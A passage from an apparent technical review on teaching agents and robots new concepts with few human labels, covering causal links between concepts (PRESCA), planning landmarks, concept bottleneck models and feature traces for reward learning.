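together with the structural equation of each later concept. The program uses new ladders to find seeds for "has a broken ladder", trains a classifier for it, and then uses this classifier to find seeds for "in the storage area". If the only known concept is the goal, the program first learns "has a ladder" from successful deliveries.

With full labelling, each intermediate concept would need about as many labels as the target. But the program uses an intermediate classifier only to propose candidates, which the user then checks, so a rough classifier is good enough if a fair share of its candidates are right. Soni and colleagues therefore get one with fewer labels by asking for bounding boxes.

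The user draws these boxes in a few pictures where the intermediate concept holds, for example around the broken ladder that the agent is carrying. The program then searches a large set of unlabelled game pictures for similar patches. It measures similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a patch into a short code and rebuild the patch from it. Training this network takes no human labels, and patches that look alike tend to get similar codes. The program can use pictures that contain a close match to one of the user's boxes as extra training examples, without asking the user about them.

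Each grid cell is 8 × 8 pixels, the same size as a patch, so a single patch can show a whole object. This suits "has a broken ladder" much better than "in the storage area", which depends on where the agent is relative to a region. A box drawn in a photograph would have to work despite changes in size, angle and lighting, which these game pictures do not have.

PRESCA tracks the share of the rough classifier's candidates that the user confirms. If that share is too low, the program collects a full set of labels for the intermediate concept and trains a better classifier. The first version of the system had no such check, and the researchers listed one as future work.

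The success rate affects how many questions it takes to collect the seeds. Suppose that during random exploration a broken ladder appears in one step out of 1,000, and that the rough classifier wrongly reports a new one in one step out of 100. About one in 11 candidates will be right, so collecting 20 seeds will take about 220 questions. If the classifier makes a false report only once in 1,000 steps, half of the candidates will be right and the same 20 seeds will take about 40 questions. A full set of labels is worth collecting in the first case but not in the second.

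### Label counts in the ladder task

Soni and colleagues tested chains of three lengths, each with "in the storage area" as the target. The user answered the following numbers of label queries:

| Known at the start | Chain length | Labels | Bounding boxes | Labels without the patch method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | – |
| Has a ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder is at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

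In all three settings, the agent trained with the learned concept delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area on all ten maps. An agent trained on the original reward alone always went against the preference.

The label counts mostly follow from budgets the researchers chose. They allowed 100 questions for positive examples of the target concept and 200 for negative ones, which accounts for 300 of the 303 labels in the shortest chain. The other three are probably candidates that the user rejected. At Bobu and colleagues' pace of 100 labels in two minutes, 303 labels take about six minutes.

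The patch method saved 28 per cent of the labels for the chain of two links and 45 per cent for the chain of three. These percentages don't count the work of drawing boxes. At the same pace, the 146 labels saved in the chain of two would take just under three minutes, so drawing 15 boxes saves time only if each takes the user less than about 12 seconds. The limit is almost the same for the longest chain. A user could plausibly draw a box around one cell of a simple picture that quickly, but the savings in human effort may be small.

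The longest chain needed only one more label than the chain of two. One likely reason is the rule about skipped questions. A ladder can help the agent reach the target only if the agent had it one step earlier, and the system recognises the goal without error, so the seeds for "has a ladder" may have needed no labels. The chain of two lacks this advantage because the agent makes some of its ladders from planks, and the user has to reject those candidates.

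The researchers used many more labels in the first version of the system, which they tested on a 6 × 6 grid. Each target concept took 500 questions for positives and 1,500 for negatives, and each intermediate concept took 375 and 1,125, which made 2,000, 3,500 and 5,000 labels for the three chain lengths. The agents always respected the preference, but reached the goal in only 89, 79 and 88 per cent of 100 trials. The agent without the preference reached it in 88 per cent, so most of the failures probably came from the reinforcement learning rather than from the concept.

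The drop from 2,000 labels to 303 in the shortest chain involved no bounding boxes. The researchers simply set a smaller budget. Their results show that about 300 labels can suffice in this domain, but not how many labels the causal link saved, because nobody measured the minimum needed with or without it.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers did not compare PRESCA with random label queries. If the concept held in 8 per cent of states, 303 random states would include about 24 positive examples, and if it held in 1 per cent, about three. PRESCA's seeds alone would give it more than that. Its advantage is therefore probably real and grows as the concept gets rarer, but the size of that advantage in the ladder task is unknown. The researchers also did not test pairwise comparisons, although they argue that these would take more feedback. They expect active learning to combine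 well with PRESCA, for example by ranking candidate states by how informative their labels would be, but leave that for later work.

The user in the experiments was a program that never made a mistake. A real person would also have to supply the causal link and draw the boxes. PRESCA tolerates some kinds of human error better than others. If a user forgets that ladders can come from planks, PRESCA will propose states in which the agent holds planks, and the user will reject them. If a link is entirely wrong, the user will reject every candidate, which wastes the user's effort but reveals the error. When a link to the goal has a single stated cause, however, PRESCA accepts the states as positive without asking, so an error in that link would put wrong labels into the training data unnoticed.

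The domain was one small grid. The researchers tested the agents on the same ten layouts that supplied their starting states, so the results do not show whether the classifier would recognise the storage area in a new layout. In the first version, only the concept classifier used pictures. The agent trained on a table of which object was in which cell, because this was faster.

Random exploration also has to reach the known event. In the longest chain, the agent has to deliver a ladder by luck before the program can learn anything. This was feasible on a small grid. If random behaviour succeeded in one attempt out of 500, collecting 20 seeds would take 10,000 attempts, or about a week for a robot that needs a minute for each. The label count does not include these attempts. Another problem arises when the concept is something the user wants the agent to avoid, because the agent has to do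 it repeatedly to learn the concept. To collect 40 seeds, the agent has to enter the storage area at least 40 times, which is harmless in a simulator but not if the area is off limits for safety reasons.

A more basic limit is that the concept must be a precondition for something the agent can recognise. The storage area qualifies because it holds the broken ladder. But if the user wants the robot to keep off a particular rug, the user has no causal link to state, because nothing in the task requires the robot to stand on the rug and so no event shows that it has.

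### Knowing the cause instead of the effect

PRESCA requires a causal path from the target concept to a known one, so the known concept must be an effect of the target. If the agent can already recognise "in the storage area" and the user wants to teach it "has a broken ladder", the same causal link gives much less help, because the known concept is now the cause.

If the agent gets a broken ladder, it must have been in the storage area, but an agent in the storage area usually won't get one. Even when it stands directly in front of a broken ladder, a random action picks it up only one time in seven. So when the program knows that the agent is in the storage area, it can infer that a positive example could arise there, but not that one has.

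To calculate the gain, let e be the share of steps in which the agent gets a broken ladder, and c the share of steps that begin in the storage area. If the program asks after random steps, a fraction e of its questions will catch a new broken ladder. If it asks only after steps that begin in the storage area, the fraction rises to e/c, because every pick-up happens there. With e = 0.001 and c = 0.08, the program needs 80 questions on average for each success instead of 1,000. If the known concept is the effect instead of the cause, the program needs only one question, provided the effect has one possible cause and the classifier is reliable.

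A known cause also lets the program label some negative examples without asking. The agent cannot have a broken ladder until it has been in the storage area, so every state before its first visit is negative. This saves some questions, but negative examples of a rare concept are not hard to find anyway. The known cause is probably most useful for exploration, because the agent can go to the storage area on purpose and try out actions there instead of waiting until it wanders in.

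### Causal links from planning models

PRESCA can take its links from the user or from a symbolic planning model. Such a model lists the actions possible in a domain, with the preconditions and effects of each, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A model of the ladder task would contain an action "pick up broken ladder" with the precondition "in the storage area" and the effect "has a broken ladder". PRESCA can take the link between these two concepts directly from the action.

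If several actions have the same effect, the program compares their preconditions. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planning program that does this automatically. LAMA looks for landmarks, facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Starting from the goal, it collects all the actions that could first make a landmark true, and any precondition they share becomes a new landmark. In the ladder task, both crafting and repairing require the agent to be at the crafting station, so "at the crafting station" must hold before "has a ladder". The two actions use different materials, so LAMA can record a disjunctive landmark, that the agent must have planks or a broken ladder. This is the same information as PRESCA's structural equation. LAMA keeps such a landmark only if it has at most four alternatives and they all use the same basic predicate.

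LAMA's search would probably miss the link to the storage area. "Has a broken ladder" is not a landmark, because the agent can use planks instead, so the program would not look for what comes before it. Finding links for PRESCA would require comparing preconditions for every concept in the model, whether or not it is a landmark.

The planning literature also separates two meanings of "just before" that PRESCA's rule does not distinguish. In a necessary ordering, T holds one step before K every time K becomes true. In a greedy-necessary ordering, T must hold one step before K only the first time K becomes true. In an example from *The LAMA Planner*, a box travels by truck to an airport and then by plane to another city. The box must be in the truck just before it first reaches the airport, but it could return there later by plane. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011), which defines greedy-necessary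 orderings, gives a similar example with stacked blocks. Block D starts on top of block C, so the top of C can first become clear only when D is removed, which requires the top of D to be clear.

PRESCA's rule, as stated, is a necessary ordering. In practice, a greedy-necessary ordering should be enough, because the agent returns to an initial state after each candidate and the program uses only the first time K becomes true. This matters because LAMA finds greedy-necessary orderings but does not look for necessary ones, and the weaker condition lets planners find many more landmarks.

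Finding every such ordering exactly is not practical. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* proves that deciding whether a greedy-necessary ordering holds is PSPACE-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for all planning problems. Practical programs therefore miss some orderings, and some kinds report false ones. If an ordering is missing, PRESCA only has to go back to the user, but a false ordering makes it waste questions, or mislabel states when it does not ask.

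### Labelling states without questions

When a planning model exists, its links can also replace most of the human answers. Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, trained classifiers on short videos of people handling everyday objects, each tagged with the name of the action it showed, such as "picking something up". The researchers wrote down the preconditions and effects of about 170 actions, and a program used them to label one image from before the action in each video and one from after it. If someone picks up a cup, the program labels the cup as not in the hand in the first image and in the hand in the second.

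Migimatsu and Bohg apply the causal rule to every action at once. When an event has several possible causes, they keep only the facts common to all of them and treat the rest as unknown, whereas PRESCA asks the user. Their method therefore needs no answers about individual images, but it learns nothing about the facts that differ between the possible causes.

The researchers estimate that an expert needs 4 working days to write the conditions, at ten minutes per action, while people would need 690 working days to label the same facts by hand in 132,853 videos. For the second figure, they assumed that a complete set of labels takes ten minutes per video, then counted only a quarter of the total time because the conditions cover about a quarter of the facts. The estimate leaves out the work of naming the action in each video, which the makers of the collection had already done.

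The researchers tested how much the incomplete labels hurt performance in a small game where they knew every fact. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. With 10,000 examples, classifiers trained on complete labels scored 1.00 on new images, and those trained on the rule's labels scored 0.96. With 100,000 examples, those trained on the rule's labels also scored 1.00. Classifiers that saw only the image before each action, or only the image after it, reached 0.94 even with twice as many examples.

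The results on real videos were less even. The overall score was 0.92, but the average over the 35 concepts was 0.65, even after the researchers gave rare concepts more weight. The score was 0.89 for "in" but only 0.16 for "far". Nobody had labelled the videos by hand, so these scores measure agreement with labels that the rules produced. Still, the classifiers were good enough for a robot to use when putting fruit into containers and replanning after failures.

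Migimatsu and Bohg point out that the approach cannot easily teach a concept that no action changes, such as "the sky is blue". The planning model must also already contain the concept. This is a problem for specifying preferences, because a user's new concept is by definition missing from the vocabulary and may well be missing from the model too.

### Learning the links themselves

A robot can also find out from which states an action succeeds, with no need for a person to label them. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes the usual procedure. The robot performs the action from many states. The states from which it reaches the desired outcome are positive examples of the precondition, and the rest are negative examples.

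This procedure learns a different concept from the one the user has in mind. If the outcome is "has a broken ladder" and the action is "pick up", the positive examples are states in which the agent stands directly in front of a broken ladder. Most positions in the storage area do not meet that condition, so with a classifier trained on these labels, the agent could walk through the area as long as it kept away from the ladder. The user's answers in PRESCA's steps 2 to 4 widen the concept from the place of the pick-up to the whole area.

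*ConditionNET* (2025) uses a similar method with recorded demonstrations. A person or a program divides each demonstration into the time before, during and after an action. Given an image and a short description of the action, a network then learns to predict whether the image shows the action's precondition, its effect or neither. The network does not break the precondition down into concepts that a user could name.

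Li and Silver (2023), in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, obtain links between named concepts. Their program groups together all the steps in which the same kind of action changed the same concepts. Whatever was true at the start of every step in a group becomes a precondition. If the agent was in the storage area each time it got a broken ladder, the program will record that link. But the program needs groundings for both concepts first, so it cannot supply the link from an unknown concept to a known one. It may also record coincidences, such as making "the light is on" a precondition because the light happened to be on in every recorded pick-up.

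Another approach is to guess the links and check them against data. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), the program guesses whether each action makes a concept true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged, then trains a classifier on the labels this guess implies. Suppose it guesses that both "gaze at the object" and "grasp the object" turn the same concept from false to true. In a demonstration where the robot gazes and then grasps, the concept must be true in the state between the two actions, because gazing has just made it true, and also false, because grasping is about to make it true. No classifier can fit both labels, so the error on held-out data stays high and the program rejects the guess.

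The number of possible guesses grows quickly with the number of actions, so Wang and colleagues use a language model to shorten the search. They treat its proposals as rough guidance because language models often get such details wrong without carefully written prompts. In principle, a language model could supply PRESCA's links in the same way, so the user would not have to state them. Checking the training error would then help catch false links, but it would miss any that agree with all the demonstrations.

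### Planning a route to informative states

Random exploration seems the easiest part of PRESCA to improve. Li and Silver studied a robot that decides both what to ask and where to go to ask it. In one of their simulated tasks, the robot must learn what "covers" means for blocks and target regions along a line. The difficult cases, in which a block covers part of a region, never occur at the start because the blocks are always placed clear of the regions. The robot has to pick up a block and put it down partly over a region before it can ask a useful question.

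The robot begins with 50 demonstrations and one positive and one negative example of each concept. It trains several networks per concept with different starting weights and averages their outputs. The average is far from both 0 and 1 when the networks disagree or are unsure. The robot asks about every concept of which it is less than about 99 per cent certain. To choose its actions, it simulates many possible sequences using the concepts and preconditions it has learned, adds up the uncertainty of the states along each, and carries out the sequence with the highest total. After each round it retrains everything.

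The researchers tested this in three simulated environments, with ten runs of 1,000 actions in each. The robot solved about as many new planning tasks as one that asked about every concept in every state, and it asked far fewer questions. It also learned from far fewer actions than a robot that moved at random. It asked mostly about the hard concepts. In the task with blocks and regions, 84 per cent of its questions were about "covers", and after 50 rounds it asked almost only about partial overlaps.

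These results suggest that much of PRESCA's random exploration is avoidable, but the conditions were easier. The robot received the exact positions of all objects rather than pictures, and it could try out plans in a perfect simulator of its environment. As in the ladder task, a program answered the questions without errors in the main experiments.

The two methods complement each other. Li and Silver's method needs a positive example of every concept before it starts, and a causal link is an easy way to find one for a rare concept. PRESCA collects its remaining positives on short random walks around the seeds, whereas an agent that planned its route, as Li and Silver's does, could go to the edge of the storage area or to a corner it had not yet asked about.

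## Correlations, definitions and object relations as links between concepts

Known concepts can reduce the number of answers a person has to give even when there is no causal link, as with the rug that a user wants the robot to keep off. The robot may already recognise "in the living room", which is usually true when it is on the rug, so an answer about one concept is evidence about the other. The user may be able to define the spot as "in the living room and in front of the sofa". Or the robot may already know the relation "on" from cups and tables, and only need to learn which object is the rug.

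### Concepts that vary together

Most research on the first idea uses concept bottleneck models, which predict an outcome in two steps. In the usual example, one network takes a photograph of a bird and outputs probabilities for a set of named concepts, such as "white wings". A second, simpler network predicts the species from those concepts alone. If a person corrects a wrong concept, the predicted species can change. Researchers have also built reward models for text this way.

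However, a standard model needs many corrections. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that it took an average of 13 corrections per photograph to raise accuracy on a collection of 200 bird species from about 68 to 90 per cent. They attribute this largely to the model treating concepts as independent, so that confirming a bird has white wings does not change the model's estimate for "white belly".

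Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop the assumption of independence. Their network works with logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and rises with p. For each photograph, the network outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance for every pair of concepts, which measures how much the two logits vary together. When a person answers a question about concept A, the standard formula for the normal distribution updates concept B:

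new mean of B = old mean of B + (covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × (new logit of A − old mean of A)

Suppose the network gives both "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" a mean logit of −1 (a probability of 27 per cent), with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 between the two logits. A person says that the bird is mainly yellow, and the program raises that logit to 2. The logit for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.4, a probability of about 80 per cent. With a covariance of 0, the probability would have stayed at 27 per cent.

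The program has to decide how far a "yes" should move the logit of concept A. Earlier bottleneck models set it to a fixed value, the 95th percentile of the predictions on the training data. If the network was already more confident than that, a "yes" would lower the logit and push the related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the value that best fits the answer within a 99 per cent confidence region around the network's prediction.

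In tests, concept accuracy rose much faster with each correction in models that included dependencies between concepts than in models that did not, and the advantage was clear after only a few corrections. Modelling the dependencies did not reduce accuracy before any correction. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 69.9 per cent, against 67.7 for the comparable standard model.

Singhi and colleagues get a similar effect by adding a small network to a bottleneck model that is already trained. After each correction, this network takes in all the concept values and revises the ones the person has not corrected. The program then asks about the concept whose revised probability is closest to 50 per cent. The table shows how many corrections per image the researchers needed to reach a given result on the birds and on a collection of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts.

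| Images | Result to reach | Corrections with the extra network | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Concept error (loss) down tenfold | 11 | 23 |
| Birds | 93.9% of species correct | about 16 | about 24 |
| Animals | Concept error (loss) down tenfold | about 16 | more than 60 |
| Animals | 98% of animals correct | 12 | 19 |

These two collections probably make the method look better than it is. All photographs of one species have the same concept labels, so the 85 animal concepts occur in at most 50 different patterns, which six ideal yes-or-no answers could distinguish. Photographs of faces have no such fixed patterns. On a collection of celebrity faces with eight concepts, the concept error, summed over all the corrections, fell by only 4 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the birds and 73 per cent for the animals. Singhi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of concepts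 and their noisy labels. A robot's surroundings are probably more like the faces, because a cup can be dirty, full or on the floor in almost any combination.

Most of these studies count corrections to a finished model, not the human labels used to train it. The bird collection came with 312 concept labels for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million in total. The model learns covariances from labels like these, so it has no covariances for a new concept at first. If a person has labelled 50 states and the observed correlation between the new concept and an old one is zero, the true correlation could still be between about −0.28 and 0.28. The experiments therefore do not show that correlations reduce the number of labels needed to teach a new concept. Correlations are more likely to help afterwards, when an agent is unsure about several concepts in the same state and can ask about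 one of them.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested their method without human labels. A language model generated 143 concepts, and the vision model CLIP labelled each image with the ones that applied. Their method still gained more from corrections than competing methods did, although this way of labelling only works for concepts that CLIP can recognise.

### Correlations that mislead

A covariance records that two concepts occurred together in the training data, whatever the reason. In Hwang and colleagues' cube experiment, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. A bottleneck model trained on such data would treat a cube's colour as strong evidence of its size. Once the colours were swapped, each correct answer about colour would make the model's estimate of size worse.

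Causal graphs limit this by letting a correction affect only the concepts below it in the graph. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts in a directed graph and predict each one partly from its parents. The program learns the graph during training. It starts with a weight for every pair of concepts, calculated from the training labels, then drops the weak links and penalises loops. On the celebrity faces, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points. Standard bottleneck models made a similar gain only after people had corrected every concept.

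The learned graph need not match real causes. On the faces, the model predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive", which is an association in the photographs rather than a cause. Dominici and colleagues say that the graph describes how the model reasons, not how the world works, and that missing or noisy labels can produce a poor graph. The graph's main advantage over a covariance is that a person can cut a link. When the researchers blocked all the paths between two concepts, the effect of one on the other fell to zero. The same procedure in standard bottleneck models left about 98 to 100 per cent of the effect.

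Other methods let people shape the graph from the start. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), a person can forbid one concept from influencing another or decide which concepts come first. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the true causal graph where one is available and otherwise generates a graph. It reports larger gains from fewer corrections than rival methods, including stochastic bottleneck models. It attributes this partly to its corrections never spreading along spurious correlations. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) asks people about the concepts at the top of the graph first, because these can influence the most others.

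A wrong answer about one concept affects the concepts linked to it, just as a correct answer does. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that the bottleneck models that gain most from correct answers also lose most from wrong ones. Vandenhirtz and colleagues assume that the user is always right, and suggest the user's own uncertainty as a topic for future work.

Links between concepts also cannot supply information that none of the concepts contains. Some models add unnamed variables to pass the missing information to the outcome, but correcting a concept may then have little effect, because the unnamed variables still hold the old information. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include 20 such variables in the covariance, so that a correction updates them too. They also train the model to predict the right outcome after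 a person has corrected every named concept. When they cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the animal concepts from 85 to 9, they report that the model predicted better than rival models and that corrections still worked.

### Concepts defined from known concepts

If the user can state a definition, the agent may need no labels. Suppose a robot can already recognise ten yes-or-no properties of an object: hot, sharp, fragile, switched on, dirty, full, heavy, wet, open and on the floor. A user can define "safe to hand to a child" as "not hot, not sharp and not switched on", and the robot can apply this definition immediately.

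A user who can't put the definition into words can still teach it through examples, and the known concepts greatly reduce the number of possibilities. If the new concept is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all be met, then each of the ten known concepts must hold, must fail or does not matter, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible definitions. An ideal yes-or-no question rules out half of the definitions that remain. Sixteen such answers can distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 definitions, so about 16 are enough to single out one. Each additional known concept adds about 1.6 answers, so a vocabulary of 28 concepts would need 45.

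At first, ordinary label queries cannot reach this ideal. Any object satisfies only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 59,049 definitions, because each known concept must either match the object or be irrelevant to the definition. If all definitions are equally likely, the probability that the user answers "yes" to the first question is only 1.7 per cent, and a "no" rules out only those 1,024 definitions.

After one positive example, each label query can halve the number of possible definitions. Suppose the user says that a particular cold, blunt, clean cup is safe to hand to a child. Only the 1,024 definitions that this cup satisfies remain, and ten answers are enough to find the right one. The robot asks about an object that is the same except for being hot. The user says "no", so "not hot" is part of the definition. It then asks about one that differs only in being dirty. The user says "yes", so "clean"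 is not part of the definition. After one question for each known concept, the definition is complete. The seed examples from the previous section could provide the first "yes". The robot must be able to find or build objects that differ in just one property, which is easy in a simulator and much harder in a kitchen.

Assuming that the concept is a conjunction reduces the number of labels the user must provide. If each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten properties could independently be a positive or a negative example, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, and the user would have to label every combination.

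A wrong assumption can go unnoticed. For example, a user might use "dangerous" to mean "hot or sharp", and the robot's first positive example might be a hot, blunt pan. The user says the same pan is not dangerous when cold, so the robot records that the object must be hot. The user says a hot, sharp object is dangerous, so the robot concludes that sharpness does not matter. It therefore learns that "dangerous" means "hot" and treats a cold knife as safe, although every answer was correct. Questions about random objects would guard against this. If a quarter of all objects are cold and sharp, five random questions have a 76 per cent chance of including one.

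The robot also inherits the errors of the concepts in the definition. If three groundings are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right at once only about 86 per cent of the time.

Definitions and examples work well together. *Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration* (2021), a report on a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a person teaching a machine to build a "corner" from blocks. The person says that the width is two. The machine shows a structure that fits this description, and the person rejects it because the second row should have one block. The machine then adds this condition. Two statements and one label were enough, but the example illustrates the programme's goal and is not a measured result.

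Zhou and Lake (2021), in *Flexible Compositional Learning of Structured Visual Concepts*, found that people could learn new combinations of abstract shapes from a few examples. Concepts with more complicated definitions take longer to learn. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 1,596 people tried to learn 112 logical concepts. They saw 25 batches of shapes, guessed which shapes belonged to the concept and then learned the right answers. Some concepts remained essentially unlearnable even after dozens of examples. The same paper describes a program that builds definitions in formal logic from 28 basic elements. The creator of the concepts chose those elements, so they suited the concepts, but a robot's vocabulary may not suit the concept its user has in mind when it enters a new home.

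A definition can also be a short program, which can count and compare as well as combine conditions. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) proposes programs as a universal way to represent concepts, because people generalise from little data and seem to store what they know in structured forms. Programs allow many more possible definitions than conjunctions do, so without a preference for short programs, an agent would need many more answers to learn a concept.

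### Relations between objects

Predicates in robot planning have slots for objects. "On(a, b)" is true when object a is on object b, and a single classifier decides whether this is true for whichever two objects fill the slots. A label for one pair therefore helps with every other pair. Four blocks form 12 ordered pairs and six blocks form 30, but the robot learns one classifier for all of them. In one of Li and Silver's simulated tasks, the robot practised with three or four blocks and then faced test problems with five or six.

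Predicates also link concepts through actions. To place a block, the robot must be holding one, so "holding" is a precondition of placing. When Li and Silver's robot simulates sequences of actions to find states worth asking about, it tries only actions whose preconditions are met according to its current classifiers. This rules out plans that start by placing a block the robot is not holding. Its choice of question still depends on how uncertain the classifiers are.

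The agent needs to use its uncertainty because the predicates it knows are too coarse to describe the most useful states. Li and Silver compared their method with GLIB, an earlier method that picks random goals made of predicates, such as "the block covers the region", and plans how to reach them. GLIB cannot aim for a block that partly overlaps a region, because its goals only distinguish covering from not covering. Li and Silver's method solved more test problems than GLIB in two of the three environments and about as many in the third, where the robot had to travel between rooms. Li and Silver suggest that GLIB is better at reaching distant states.

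As in the task with blocks and regions, most questions in the other two environments were about the hard predicates. In the two-room environment, 45 per cent were about "on", which depends on the three-dimensional positions of two blocks, and 1.7 per cent were about "the light is on", which depends on a single number. In the block-stacking environment, 80 per cent were about "on" and 0.1 per cent were about whether the gripper was open.

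Besides the starting examples, people supplied the names of the predicates and the types of object each applies to. The robot learned the classifiers, preconditions and effects. The researchers also had to help with "clear", which means that nothing is on top of a block. Each classifier receives data only about the objects in its slots, so the one for "clear" had no data about the other blocks. The researchers therefore added a value to each block's data that records whether its top is free, in effect supplying the link between "clear" and "on" by hand.

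Classifier errors can make the robot miss real preconditions, because it keeps only those that its classifiers mark as true in every recorded step. Suppose "holding" is a precondition for placing a block, and its classifier correctly detects it 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that the classifier is right in all of 50 recorded steps is only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If it is wrong even once, the robot drops the precondition and may plan to place blocks it is not holding.

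Li and Silver tested the effect of wrong answers by flipping 5 per cent of the labels in the task with blocks and regions. The robot asked many more questions, solved fewer problems, and varied more from run to run. In the main experiments, the robot failed in two ways. Sometimes it found no plan within ten seconds, which poor classifiers or poor preconditions could cause. Other times it carried out a plan and wrongly classified the result as a success, which happened only when the classifier for a predicate in the goal was wrong.

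The method would also take more of a person's time than the number of questions suggests. With all the retraining, a run typically took 3 to 36 hours, and a person would have had to be available for questions throughout.

In *InterPreT*, a person gives explanations in ordinary language, not only yes-or-no answers. If the person asks the robot to stack a red block on a coaster, a language model detects that the robot has no predicate for one object being on another and adds it to the list to learn. A language model then writes the predicate's grounding as program code. When the robot falls short of the goal, the person explains what is still missing, and the system turns the explanation into labels for correcting the code. Explanations of preconditions can likewise introduce a new predicate, such as "this object can be grasped", and add it to the action's preconditions. Here the precondition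 does determine which concept the robot learns next.

Several systems from 2025 that an earlier section described, including Wang and colleagues', take predicates from recorded demonstrations and pretrained models and do not question a person during learning. This spares people the effort of answering questions but also removes their chance to correct a link. The robot tends to discover a missing precondition when it tries the action and fails. It can fail to notice a coincidental precondition, such as "the light is on" for picking up a block, because it will not plan to pick up a block in the dark and so may never collect the example that would prove the precondition wrong.

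## Richer human input than yes-or-no labels

A yes-or-no label records whether a concept holds in one state, but many of the concepts people care about come in degrees. A robot carrying coffee, for example, can pass closer to a laptop or farther from it, and can tilt the cup a little or a lot. Robotics researchers call a graded concept a feature when it is part of a reward function. A person could teach a feature by rating states from 0 to 1, but the robot would need very many ratings, and people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on what they want. They find it easier to order or compare states, so several research groups have designed types of input in which people do this for a single feature.

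### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature trace, in which a person guides the robot arm by hand from where a feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way. The person gives no numbers and does not have to perform the task.

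The method, FERL for short, assumes that the feature never increases along the path, so every earlier state has at least as much of it as every later one. A trace of n states therefore gives n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs, so one arm movement recorded as 20 states gives 190. These pairs carry less information than 190 separate answers, because the 19 pairs of neighbouring states imply all the others, but they still carry more than a single label.

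If moving the arm and saving the recording takes 15 seconds per trace, ten traces take two and a half minutes. In that time, the expert who labelled 100 states in two minutes would label about 125.

### Training a feature from traces

A small neural network φ takes the state and outputs the strength of the feature. The Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature in place of the reward, turns two outputs into P(s ≻ s′), the probability that the feature is stronger in s than in s′. For all pairs in which s comes before s′ in the same trace, the program minimises

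L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

If the network outputs 3 for the earlier state and 1 for the later one, P is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the outputs are swapped, the pair adds 2.13. Because the formula allows for some error, a trace that briefly goes the wrong way does little harm.

Ordering alone leaves the traces on different scales. The network could let one trace fall from 5 to 3 and another from 2 to 0, although both began above the laptop. FERL therefore assumes by default that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. A second loss covers all pairs of starting states and all pairs of end states:

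L_equiv = −Σ [ log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s) ]

A pair adds a minimum of 1.39 to this loss, when the two outputs are equal, and 2.25 if they differ by 2. The program minimises L_ord + λ L_equiv, where the constant λ sets the weight of the second term. The traces in the arm experiments averaged 31 states, so ten of them give 10 × 465 = 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of equal states.

The default assumption about the feature's values at the start and end of a trace sometimes fails. A person may begin a trace where the feature is only half as strong as it can be, and the second loss would then push the learned value there up to the maximum. In the fuller account of the method, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let the person attach a percentage to the start or end of a trace. They needed this for a feature that is strongest above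 either of two objects and weaker in the space between them.

Traces also work less well for concepts that switch on and off. If someone guided the ladder-task agent out of the storage area, the concept of being inside the area would be true for several states and then false for the rest. But the ordering loss would push the network's output down at every step, so the network would learn something like depth inside the area. Label queries suit such concepts better.

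The person also has to vary the traces. If every trace led from the laptop towards the left side of the table, the network could learn "far to the right" instead of "close to the laptop". The researchers' traces led away from the laptop in several directions and at several heights.

### Detecting a missing feature and updating the reward

FERL can start from a person's push. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup over the laptop and the person shoves the arm aside. The robot first has to decide whether the features it already knows can explain the push. It works out a*, the most efficient push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push a:

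confidence ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where ‖a‖ is the strength of the push. Suppose the only known feature is height above the table. A sideways push of strength 5 leaves the height unchanged, and no push at all would have done the same, so the difference is 25 and the confidence is proportional to 1/25 = 0.04. If the person instead pushes the arm down with strength 5 and the most efficient push has strength 4.9, the difference is 0.99 and the confidence is about 25 times as high. When the confidence falls below a set threshold, the robot asks for traces.

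A clumsy push is also inefficient, so the test may trigger a request for a feature that the person never had in mind. The test can miss a new feature that changes together with a known one.

Once the robot has the new feature, it adds it to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the original push. The robot works out how the push would have bent the rest of its path. With Φ for the total of each feature along a path, the weights θ change as follows:

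new θ = old θ − α (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

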